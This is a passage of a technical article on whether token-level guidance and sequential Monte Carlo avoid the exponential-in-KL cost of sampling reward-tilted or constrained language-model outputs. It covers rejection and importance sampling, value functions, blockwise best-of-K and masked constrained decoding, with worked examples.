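# Do sequential resampling and token-level guidance avoid the exponential-in-KL cost of sampling from a language model?

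## The sampling problem and its exponential cost

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. To write an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Users often want answers from a somewhat different distribution, one that favors answers a reward function rates highly or excludes answers that break a rule (for example, code that does not compile). They can retrain the model, or they can leave it unchanged and use more computation during generation, for instance by drawing many answers and keeping one.

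The computation needed to sample from a target distribution depends on its KL divergence from the model's own distribution. If the program can only draw complete answers and then keep or discard them, the number of draws grows exponentially with that divergence, which itself usually grows with the answer's length $H$. Two families of methods intervene before the answer is complete. Token-level guidance adjusts the probabilities of each next token, using an estimate of how well the answer will turn out. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial answers in parallel and copies the promising ones. With these methods, computation might grow only polynomially with length, for example as $H^2$ or $H^3$, and the question is under what conditions it does.

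### Base model, score and target

Write $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$ for an answer of $H$ tokens. The number $H$ is the horizon. The base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the language model before any steering, and the probability it gives to a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_1, \dots, y_{h-1}).$$

The prompt stays fixed throughout, so the notation omits it. A score $\tau(y) \ge 0$ rates each complete answer. The target distribution multiplies the two and rescales the result so that it sums to one:

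$$\pi^{\star}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\tau(y).$$

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up and calls the task of drawing from $\pi^{\star}$ test-time alignment. Two kinds of score cover most uses. With a reward $r(y)$ and a temperature $\beta$, the score $\tau(y) = \exp(r(y)/\beta)$ gives the distribution that best trades off expected reward against departure from the base model, and a smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to reward. With a score that is 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for the rest, the target is the base model conditioned on producing an acceptable answer.

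Nobody can evaluate the target distribution directly, because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens. A program can enumerate all one-token answers, but *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) notes that there is no direct way to draw exactly from the target for longer answers.

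Sampling from the target also differs from finding one good answer, because a sampler must return each answer with its probability under the target. A search can stop at the first high-scoring answer and return it every time, but a program that did this would fail almost completely as a sampler.

### Two ways to measure distance

In the theory, a sampler's error is the total variation distance between its output distribution and the target, which is the largest difference in the probability the two distributions give to any event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.01, the probability that a single output passes any given yes-or-no test is within one percentage point of what it would be under the target.

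The distance that sets the price is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence of the target from the base model, which is the average log ratio of their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{\star}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi^{\star}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of $e \approx 2.72$. The average is over answers from the target, so the KL divergence is large when the base model rarely writes typical target answers. The order of the two distributions matters, because the divergence in the other direction is infinite if the score is zero for some answers that the base model produces, even though sampling may still be easy.

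### Keeping or discarding whole answers

Both classical methods use the importance weight $w(y) = \pi^{\star}(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which equals $\tau(y)/Z$.

Rejection sampling (von Neumann, 1951) needs a number $M$ at least as large as every weight. The program draws an answer $y$ from the base model, accepts it with probability $w(y)/M$, and otherwise draws again. The chance of drawing $y$ and accepting it is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)/M = \pi^{\star}(y)/M$, which is proportional to the target, so accepted answers follow the target exactly. These chances sum to $1/M$ over all $y$, so the program needs $M$ draws on average. It doesn't need to know $Z$, because it can use an upper bound on the score $\tau$ instead of one on $w$. The smallest valid $M$ is the largest weight over all sequences, which Rohatgi and colleagues call the sequence-level coverage.

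A cleverer acceptance rule does not reduce the number of draws needed. *On Channel Simulation with Causal Rejection Samplers* (2024) proves that any exact sampler that inspects draws in order, and decides when to stop without looking ahead, needs on average at least as many draws as the largest weight. This is because the chance of returning an answer from some set $A$ cannot exceed the base probability of $A$ times the expected number of draws. If the target gives $A$ a thousand times the probability that the base model does, the sampler needs at least a thousand draws on average.

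If an approximate sample is enough, the program can cap the weights at a threshold $M$ below the true maximum and stop after $N$ draws. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyzes language-model sampling using this modified procedure. Shin, Jun and Pang (2026) explain in *Uniform Race* that a low cap distorts the output by clipping large weights, while a high cap makes it more likely that all $N$ draws are rejected, which happens with probability roughly $\exp(-N/M)$. Their own method needs no threshold. It divides each weight by an independent random number between 0 and 1 and returns the answer with the highest result, and its error is never worse than the bound for the best threshold chosen in hindsight. Even so, when weights can reach $C$, any rule that returns one of $N$ draws has a worst-case total variation error of at least $(1 - 1/C)^N$, because the target may concentrate on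 an answer that each draw produces with probability only $1/C$. This bound stays near 1 until $N$ is comparable to $C$.

Importance sampling keeps all the draws and weights them. To estimate the average of a quantity $f$ under the target, it computes $\sum_i \tau(y_i) f(y_i) / \sum_i \tau(y_i)$, in which the unknown $Z$ cancels. To get a single answer instead of an average, it picks one of the $N$ draws with probability proportional to its weight. Language model researchers call this selection method soft best-of-N when the score is an exponentiated reward.

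### How many draws importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, gave the standard answer: about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ draws are both necessary and sufficient, provided that the log weight concentrates around its mean. Let $L$ be the KL divergence, let $Y$ be an answer from the target, and take $t \ge 0$. With $n = \exp(L + t)$ draws, the expected error of the basic estimate, the average of $w(y_i) f(y_i)$, is at most

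$$\|f\| \left( e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr(\log w(Y) > L + t/2)} \right),$$

where $\|f\|$ is the root mean square of $f$ under the target. They prove a similar bound for the version in which $Z$ cancels. The exponential term shrinks as the budget rises above $e^L$. The probability under the root is small only if target answers seldom have a log weight far above average.

The lower bound matters more here and has a short proof. The weight has mean 1 under the base model, so by Markov's inequality a single draw has a weight above $e^{L - t/2}$ with probability at most $e^{-L + t/2}$. Over $n = e^{L - t}$ draws, the chance of seeing any such weight is at most $e^{-t/2}$. If the log weight concentrates near $L$, nearly all answers from the target do have weights above $e^{L - t/2}$. So with too small a budget, the program almost certainly holds no answer typical of the target, however it chooses among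 its draws. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives a similar limit from the fact that the KL divergence between any set of weights on $N$ points and equal weights is at most $\log N$. $N$ draws therefore cannot represent a target whose KL divergence from the base is larger than $\log N$.

In many large systems the log weight $L$ is concentrated because it is a sum of many weakly related terms, so it grows in proportion to their number while its fluctuations grow only as the square root. The definition of $\pi^{\star}$ doesn't guarantee this concentration. For example, suppose a target copies the base model 95% of the time and puts the other 5% on answers with weight $e^{40}$. Its KL divergence is just under 2 nats, so $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ is about 7, yet reproducing that 5% at roughly the right frequency takes on the order of $10^{17}$ draws. *The Sample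 Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) shows that, in general, if all one knows is a bound on the KL divergence, coming within total variation $\varepsilon$ of the target takes up to about $\exp(\mathrm{KL}/\varepsilon)$ draws, and it constructs pairs of distributions that need nearly that many.

Textbooks usually choose the size of an importance sample from the variance of its weights, which gives a larger number than the KL divergence does. This variance is the chi-squared divergence, and adding one to it gives the average of $w(Y)$ under the target. The KL divergence is the average of $\log w(Y)$, and by Jensen's inequality its exponential is never more than the average of $w(Y)$. A few very large weights can dominate the average of $w(Y)$ while barely changing the average of $\log w(Y)$. Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate this with binomial distributions.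 For the number of heads in 100 tosses, with a fair coin as the base and a coin that lands heads 70% of the time as the target, the KL divergence gives about 3,700 draws and the variance about 2.8 million. The log weight still fluctuates by nearly 4 nats, so the 3,700 is accurate only to within a factor of about 50. The variance can even be infinite while the KL divergence is finite, which is why Sanz-Alonso treats a small mean squared error as sufficient but not necessary for success.

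Papers from late 2026 describe the threshold more precisely but don't change its location. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac et al., 2026) shows that the estimate converges exactly when $w(Y)/n$ tends to zero under the target, which settles the range around $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ that the original theorem left open. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann et al., 2026) relates the sharpness of the threshold to the variance of the log weight. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) bounds how far soft best-of-N departs from the base model, even when rewards are unbounded.

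### An example with three letters

In a toy case from Rohatgi and colleagues, which later sections also use, the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c. The base model picks each of the $H$ tokens uniformly and independently, so all $3^H$ strings are equally likely. The score is 1 if the string contains no c and 0 otherwise. The target is therefore uniform over the $2^H$ strings of a's and b's.

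A string from the base model avoids c with probability $(2/3)^H$, so every permitted string has the same weight, $(3/2)^H$. The KL divergence is $H \ln 1.5$, or about 0.405 nats per token. The complications of the previous section do not arise because the log weight is constant, so the largest weight, $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ and the variance figure are all equal. Li and colleagues confirm that for a constant weight the critical sample size is exactly one over the probability of the event.

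| Horizon $H$ | KL divergence (nats) | Whole-string draws per accepted sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 58 |
| 20 | 8.1 | 3,300 |
| 50 | 20.3 | $6.4 \times 10^{8}$ |
| 100 | 40.5 | $4.1 \times 10^{17}$ |

At a million strings per second, the last row means a wait of about 13,000 years for one sample. Yet anyone can draw from this target by tossing a fair coin 100 times and writing a for heads and b for tails. (Finding one permitted string is easier still, since a hundred a's will do, but a program that always returned that string would be at a total variation distance of almost exactly 1 from the target.)

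### The argument for escape

The coin succeeds because it applies the ban on c at every token, rather than relying on a whole string to comply by chance. The argument for token-level guidance and sequential Monte Carlo generalises this and has five premises.

1. **The one-shot cost is exp(KL).** A method that draws complete answers from the base model and then selects among them needs about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ draws, given concentration.

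2. **KL adds up over tokens.** The chain rule, which *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) writes out for models that generate token by token, splits the divergence between two distributions over whole sequences into a sum of next-token divergences, averaged over prefixes from the first distribution. For the target and the base model it reads
$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{\star}} \left[ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi^{\star}(\cdot \mid y_{<h}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<h}) \big) \right],$$
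where $y_{<h}$ is the prefix before token $h$. If each token contributes a similar amount, the total grows in proportion to $H$ and the one-shot cost exponentially in $H$. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) draws the same consequence for distributions with many independent coordinates.

3. **Each step can be paid for separately.** The exponential of a sum is a product, so a one-shot method multiplies the costs of the individual tokens. A method that corrects each token before moving to the next would add them. In the three-letter case a correct token takes 1.5 draws on average, which makes 150 token draws for the whole string.

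4. **A usable value estimate exists at every step.** To correct a token the program must know how well answers that continue from it tend to score. The exact quantity is the value function, the expected final score of a prefix when the base model completes it. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, describe it as generally intractable, so the premise is that some approximation, learned or heuristic, is good enough and affordable.

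5. **The errors of the estimate do not multiply.** An approximation is a little wrong at each of $H$ steps. If errors of 5% all pushed the same way and compounded, they would amount to a factor of about 130 after 100 tokens, and an exponential in $H$ would be back under another name.

If all five conditions hold, the compute needed to draw a sample is roughly the horizon times the compute needed for one corrected token, perhaps with a further polynomial factor to control the errors.

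## How an exact value function divides the cost among tokens

Given the exact expected score of every partial answer, a program could correct each token as it went and sample exactly from the target distribution. The computation required would then depend on how evenly the KL divergence is spread across the tokens. Exact values are rarely available and good estimates take a lot of computation to learn, but the exact case shows how much computation token-by-token correction can save at most, and when it saves none.

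### The value function and the next-token identity

Write $y_{\le h}$ for the first $h$ tokens of an answer and $y_{<h}$ for the prefix one token shorter. In this notation the value function, the expected final score of a prefix, is

$$V^{\star}(y_{\le h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\tau(y) \mid y_{\le h}\big].$$

The value of the empty prefix is the normalizing constant $Z$, and the value of a complete answer is its score $\tau(y)$. The value of any incomplete prefix is the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities.

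To get the target probability of a prefix, add up the target probabilities of all its completions. Every term contains the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le h})/Z$, and what remains sums to the value:

$$\pi^{\star}(y_{\le h}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le h})\, V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}{Z}.$$

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, show that any function that reweights the base model's prefixes into the target's must equal $V^{\star}$ up to a constant factor. Dividing the equation by the same equation for $y_{<h}$ removes $Z$ and gives the next-token identity:

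$$\pi^{\star}(y_h \mid y_{<h}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{<h})\, \frac{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}{V^{\star}(y_{<h})}.$$

Suppose the base model starts its answers with "yes" and "no" equally often, and that 90% of the "yes" answers are acceptable, compared with 10% of the "no" answers. The value before the first token is 0.5, so the ratios are 1.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no", and the target starts with "yes" 90% of the time. A filter that only removed forbidden tokens would leave the split at 50–50, because neither word is forbidden by itself.

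Sampling each token from the right-hand side of the identity is exact. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, and in that product every intermediate value occurs once above the line and once below it:

$$\prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}{V^{\star}(y_{<h})} = \frac{V^{\star}(y)}{V^{\star}(\varnothing)} = \frac{\tau(y)}{Z}.$$

Multiplying by the base probability leaves $\pi^{\star}(y)$. In the three-letter example, a prefix of length $h$ has value $(2/3)^{H-h}$ if it contains no c, and zero otherwise. Adding an a or a b therefore raises the value by a factor of 1.5, which turns that letter's base probability of 1/3 into 1/2, so the choice between a and b is a fair coin flip.

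Taking logarithms of the product and averaging over answers from the target gives the chain rule for KL in terms of values:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^{\star}}\left[\log \frac{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}{V^{\star}(y_{<h})}\right].$$

Each token's share of the divergence is the average rise in log value it brings. If answers vary in length, the end-of-answer marker also counts as a token. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) states that the token divergences sum to the sequence divergence when both use the same distribution over finished sequences and matching next-token probabilities.

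### Averaging the score rather than the reward

When the score is $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, the value function averages the exponentiated reward. Some guidance methods average the reward itself, which gives a different sampler. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), Mudgal, Lee and colleagues train a scorer to predict the expected reward of a prefix, and multiply each next-token probability by the exponential of that prediction. Their rule exactly solves an objective they define one token at a time, but the resulting distribution over whole answers is generally not $\pi^{\star}$.

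For example, take $\beta = 1$ and suppose the base model gives two openings equal probability. The first always leads to a reward of 2, and the second leads to a reward of 0 or 4 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 2, so the expected-reward rule also gives them equal probability. Their values are $e^2 \approx 7.4$ and $(1 + e^4)/2 \approx 27.8$, so the target gives the second opening a probability of 79%.

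The error comes from the constants that rescale each next-token distribution. These constants cancel along the answer when $V^{\star}$ is used, but expected rewards leave a factor that can differ from one answer to another. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, finds that next-token targets built from expected rewards multiply to the whole-answer target only when the accumulated constants are the same for every answer. Replacing expected rewards with "soft" values, $\beta \log V^{\star}$ in the notation used here, recovers the target. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) calls the telescoping of soft values standard and warns that an arbitrary scorer of text need not have this property.

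### Counting the draws

Rejection sampling works on single tokens as it does on whole answers, with $V^{\star}(y_{\le h})/V^{\star}(y_{<h})$ as the importance weight. The smallest upper bound on this weight that holds for every prefix is the token-level coverage,

$$C_{\text{tok}} = \max_{h,\, y_{\le h}} \frac{\pi^{\star}(y_h \mid y_{<h})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{<h})} = \max_{h,\, y_{\le h}} \frac{V^{\star}(y_{\le h})}{V^{\star}(y_{<h})},$$

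which is the largest factor by which one token can raise the value. With this bound each token takes $C_{\text{tok}}$ draws on average, and the answer takes $H\, C_{\text{tok}}$. Each draw also needs an evaluation of the value function. The version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyze estimates the rescaling constant from extra draws and allows a failure probability of $\varepsilon/H$ at each token, which adds only a constant and logarithmic factors.

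Whole-answer rejection takes $C_{\text{seq}}$ draws, where $C_{\text{seq}}$ is the sequence-level coverage. A sequence ratio is a product of $H$ token ratios, so $C_{\text{seq}}$ can be as large as $C_{\text{tok}}^H$. If the base model tosses a fair coin $H$ times and the target is the all-heads string, every token ratio is 2 and the sequence ratio is $2^H$. Token-by-token rejection then takes $2H$ tosses on average, while whole-string rejection takes $2^H$ strings. The gap between 150 letters and $4 \times 10^{17}$ strings in the three-letter example has the same cause.

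Token-level coverage can exceed sequence-level coverage when the maximum is taken over all prefixes, although Rohatgi and colleagues also state that it never does. Suppose half of the base model's answers open well and are always acceptable, while the other half open badly and are acceptable one time in a thousand. The sequence-level coverage is about 2. But after a bad opening, an acceptable continuation has a ratio of 1,000, so the token-level coverage is 1,000. A program that set its acceptance rule for the worst prefix would be hundreds of times slower than whole-answer rejection. If it used a separate bound for each prefix, it would need about four draws in total, because bad openings are very rare under the target.

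For real language models, the worst ratio over all prefixes may be a poor guide to the typical amount of computation. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen et al., 2026) includes a test in which the exact value function is computable. The base distribution is the output of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, under one prompt, and the target is its output under another. An answer's score is the ratio of its probabilities under the two prompts, and a prefix's value is the same ratio for the prefix. Even in this setting, the paper describes the worst-case token-level coverage as "extremely large and essentially impossible to compute", and uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})/H$, the average divergence per token, as a stand-in. However, an average of logarithms can hide a few steps that require a great deal of computation, and those steps determine whether splitting the work among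 tokens reduces the total.

### When one step carries the divergence

The chain rule says that divergences add up. It doesn't say that the steps are cheap. Suppose that step $h$ carries $k_h$ nats and takes $e^{k_h}$ draws, as it does when the target restricts that step to a set of tokens with base probability $e^{-k_h}$. If the $k_h$ sum to $L$, a whole-answer method needs $e^L$ draws and a step-by-step method needs

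$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} e^{k_h}, \qquad \text{which lies between } H e^{L/H} \text{ and } e^{L} + H - 1.$$

The exponential is convex, so the lower figure applies when all steps have equal shares of the divergence and the upper figure applies when a single step has all of it. In the following table, the length is fixed at 100 tokens and the total divergence at 40.5 nats, as in the three-letter example, and only the number of tokens that share the divergence varies.

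| Tokens sharing the 40.5 nats | Draws for each of those tokens | Token draws for the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 150 |
| 10 | 58 | 670 |
| 5 | 3,300 | 17,000 |
| 2 | $6.4 \times 10^{8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 1 | $4.1 \times 10^{17}$ | $4.1 \times 10^{17}$ |

In the last row, the target requires one token that the base model picks once in $4 \times 10^{17}$ attempts and doesn't change how the other 99 are chosen. Token-by-token rejection then takes as many attempts as whole-answer rejection, though each attempt is one token long instead of a hundred. Each token can still be sampled separately, but nearly all the attempts go to that one token.

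So a small average divergence per token is not enough to keep the number of draws polynomial in $H$. Under this method, the largest share must also be small. A step with a share of $c \log H$ nats takes $H^c$ draws, which is polynomial for a fixed $c$, but a step whose share grows in proportion to $H$ takes exponentially many.

### Listing tokens and sampling sentences

When each step is a single token, the program can avoid the repeated draws in the last row of the table. A language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once, so the program can multiply each probability by the value of the resulting prefix, rescale, and draw once. Rohatgi and colleagues count one value evaluation per vocabulary entry per step, for a total of $H$ times the vocabulary size, regardless of coverage. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the step with the rare token takes 50,000 evaluations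 instead of $4 \times 10^{17}$ draws.

Fifty thousand evaluations per token would still be slow if each required a separate neural network run. Zhao and colleagues design their learned value estimate so that a transformer can compute the sum over the vocabulary. The last token is harder because the true score may come from a separate reward model or classifier. They therefore use an approximation when proposing that token.

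The program can't list every option when each step is a whole sentence, because there are about $10^{94}$ possible sentences of 20 tokens. It can only sample sentences and accept or reject them, so the number of draws it needs depends on the coverage of a whole sentence. In the three-letter example, each block of 20 letters needs about 3,300 draws. Five blocks therefore require sampling about 330,000 letters, compared with 150 when each step is a single letter.

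A program's designer might accept this drawback because the scorer works poorly in the middle of a sentence. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the common observation that a complete segment of text is easier to score than an incomplete one. A form of the hard case therefore remains when the target requires a sentence that the base model almost never writes and the available values don't distinguish a promising beginning of that sentence from any other. The program can then produce the sentence only by chance. With the exact value after every token, it could build the sentence one token at a time.

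### Moving far from the base model

The chain rule applies to any procedure that intervenes at every step, even one not designed to sample from the target. Mudgal and colleagues introduced one example, blockwise best-of-$K$. It draws $K$ continuations of a fixed length from the base model, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats from there until the answer ends.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, bound how far this procedure moves. Call its output distribution $\hat\pi$. Ordinary best-of-$n$ on whole answers has a divergence from the base model of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Applying this bound to each block and adding with the chain rule gives

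$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of blocks}] \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right).$$

With $K = 16$, each block contributes at most 1.84 nats, so 20 blocks contribute at most 36.7 nats. The program generates about as many tokens as 16 complete answers contain. The whole-answer formula gives 36.7 nats only when $n$ is about $e^{37.7}$, or $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ answers.

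The comparison is between two upper bounds. Earlier papers had treated the whole-answer formula as an equality, but Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has two equally likely outputs. The divergence of best-of-$n$ from that model never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. They also show that the formula is nearly exact when the $n$ samples are very unlikely to contain the same output twice. The blockwise bound should therefore be tightest for long, varied blocks and loosest for single tokens with few plausible choices.

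Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection needed far fewer samples when they rewarded a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, for writing long replies. Blockwise selection with $K = 6$ gave about the same length and divergence as best-of-50 on whole replies, although they calculated both divergences from the upper bounds. With rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, or for the quality of summaries, blockwise selection did not match best-of-$K$ on whole replies. Shorter blocks generally gave a worse win rate for the same divergence.

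None of this concerns closeness to $\pi^{\star}$, and Mudgal and colleagues say that they did not design blockwise selection to solve the whole-answer problem optimally. Suppose the base model writes 100 letters by tossing a fair coin between a and b, and the score doubles with every a. The target then writes a two-thirds of the time. Blockwise best-of-16 with one-letter blocks and exact values writes an a unless all 16 draws are b's, so it returns a hundred a's in 99.8% of runs. The target gives that string a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-18}$, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is almost 1. The three divergences involved have quite different sizes:

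| Divergence | Averaged over answers from | What it measures | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\star} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | the target | the cost of sampling the target from whole answers | 5.7 nats |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ | the procedure's output | how far the procedure moved from the base model | 69.3 nats |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\star})$ | the procedure's output | how far the procedure ended up from the target | 40.5 nats |

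For any output distribution the last two are related by

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\star}) = \mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}[\log \tau(y)] + \log Z.$$

Moving away from the base model brings the output closer to the target only if the average log score rises by more than the divergence from the base model does. In the coin example, the program starts 5.9 nats from the target, measured in this direction. Its average log score then rises by 34.7 nats, but its divergence from the base model rises by 69.3 nats, so it ends up farther from the target.

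Rohatgi and colleagues observed a similar collapse with a trained language model and a learned value function. The task was to complete a string of nested brackets correctly, starting from a prefix that the base model handles badly. They drew 3,000 completions with each method. About 84 of the base model's completions (2.8%) were correct. These are exact samples from the target, and they included 43 different strings. Blockwise best-of-16 with one-token blocks produced about 2,900 correct completions (96.4%), but these included only three different strings. Sampling each token in proportion to base probability times estimated value produced 58% correct completions, which included 132 different strings.

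## Token-by-token guidance with an approximate value function

The guided sampler in the bracket task still made mistakes, because its learned estimate was wrong at some prefixes and it had no other guide. Practical guidance always has this weakness. The program puts a value estimate $\hat V$ where the next-token identity calls for $V^{\star}$, and draws each token from

$$\hat\pi(y_h \mid y_{<h}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid y_{<h})\, \hat V(y_{\le h})}{\bar V(y_{<h})}, \qquad \bar V(y_{<h}) = \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid y_{<h})\, \hat V(y_{<h}, a).$$

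Here $\bar V(y_{<h})$ is the estimate after one more token, averaged over the possible next tokens. The rule divides by this average, so only the relative sizes of the estimates for those tokens matter, and doubling all of them has no effect.

With exact values, $\bar V$ and $V^{\star}$ agree at every prefix and the intermediate values cancel. An estimate can disagree with its own average one token later, and the mismatch stays in the output:

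$$\hat\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \frac{\hat V(y)}{\hat V(\varnothing)} \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\hat V(y_{<h})}{\bar V(y_{<h})}.$$

If the program uses the true score for complete answers, so that $\hat V(y) = \tau(y)$, everything before the product sign is proportional to the target, and the product is the error. This error has one factor per token and can be harmless or enormous, depending on how the factors combine.

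### Learned estimates since 2021

Kevin Yang and Dan Klein introduced this kind of guidance for language models in FUDGE ("future discriminators for generation", 2021). They trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have a desired attribute, and multiplied the next-token probabilities by its prediction. Mudgal and colleagues extended the idea to general rewards in Controlled Decoding (2023). Zhu and Lu treat the two as one training method, which samples complete answers from the base model and fits $\hat V$ to minimize the squared difference between its output at each prefix and the answer's final score. The conditional average minimizes squared error, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the fit converges to $V^{\star}$. In practice, as Rohatgi and colleagues note, the network may be unable to represent $V^{\star}$, the optimizer may stop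 short of the best fit, and the data are finite.

Current systems mostly differ in what they predict and how they use the prediction. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines the value as the probability that the finished answer will be safe. *KARL* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether a search agent will succeed and keeps the highest-valued branch, so it is a search method rather than a sampler. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) fits only the aggregate of an answer's token values to the final reward, and argues against fitting every token to that same reward. This lets values vary within an answer, but it also leaves more ways to divide the reward among the tokens.

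A common shortcut for reducing the number of evaluations, described in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025), is to compute values only for the $k$ tokens most likely under the base model and give all other tokens the value of the current prefix. This compares estimates at two consecutive lengths, so a mismatch between $\hat V$ and $\bar V$ immediately distorts the choice of token.

For reasoning problems, guidance is usually applied to whole steps of the solution. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026), the base model proposes up to five candidates for each step. The method accepts a candidate with probability $(v\hat q)^{\alpha}$, where $v$ is a verifier's probability that the step is correct, $\hat q$ is a learned probability that the solution will end correctly, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of guidance. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at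 random, favoring high scores. It generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote on the answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\alpha = 10$, it averaged 63.1% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 59.4% for a verifier-weighted vote over 25 unguided solutions. Both methods generated about 15,000 tokens per problem.

These accuracy gains are little evidence of closeness to a target distribution. The acceptance rule samples its local target exactly only when it accepts a candidate, and it ran out of candidates at about 46% of steps even with $\alpha = 1$. Larger values of $\alpha$ add another error, because the method uses a power of the average where the exact rule requires the average of a power. If half of all continuations are certainly right and half certainly wrong, the exact factor is 0.5 for any $\alpha$, while the method's factor at $\alpha = 10$ is $\hat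 q^{10}$, or about 0.001.

### Masking illegal tokens

The most widely used value estimate requires no training. To get valid JSON from a model, for example, a program uses a parser to find the next tokens that could still lead to a valid string. It then masks every other token by setting its probability to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) names XGrammar and Outlines as production tools that do this. In the notation above, the mask sets $\hat V = 1$ for every prefix that has some valid completion and $\hat V = 0$ for the rest.

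The mask is correct when it assigns 0 but crude when it assigns 1. The true value is the probability that the base model would complete the prefix validly, and the mask assigns 1 whether that probability is 0.9 or 0.001. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that masked decoding produces only valid strings, and gives a small example in which it does not sample from the base model conditioned on validity.

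The size of the distortion follows from the product formula. For a mask, $\bar V(y_{<h})$ is the share of next-token probability that falls on legal tokens. Call it $m(y_{<h})$. Each valid string then comes out with probability

$$\hat\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\prod_{h=1}^{H} m(y_{<h})}.$$

Suppose one string passes a point where the allowed tokens have a combined probability of one in a thousand, and another string never reaches a point where any token is forbidden. Masking produces the first string a thousand times too often relative to the second. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a program gets to such a point by starting on a likely string that the constraint forbids. By the time the mask blocks a token, only unlikely endings remain.

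For example, Rohatgi and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for a one-sentence, 32-token story without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 unguided responses complied. Masked decoding complied by construction, but one of its stories was about someone who "wants to buy two hamburgars". The model had begun a word that it could not spell correctly without an "e".

Masking is exact when all legal next tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid ending. In the three-letter example, $m$ is 2/3 at every step, so every permitted string gets the same correction and the output is correctly uniform. A uniform base model doesn't guarantee that masking is exact. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example where the model assigns equal probability to 17 valid strings. Each should be sampled with probability 1/17, but masking favors some over others.

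Two papers from 2025 correct the distortion by weighting or resampling partial answers: *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula et al.) and *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin et al.). The second also avoids checking the constraint for every token in the vocabulary.

### A small bias repeated at every token

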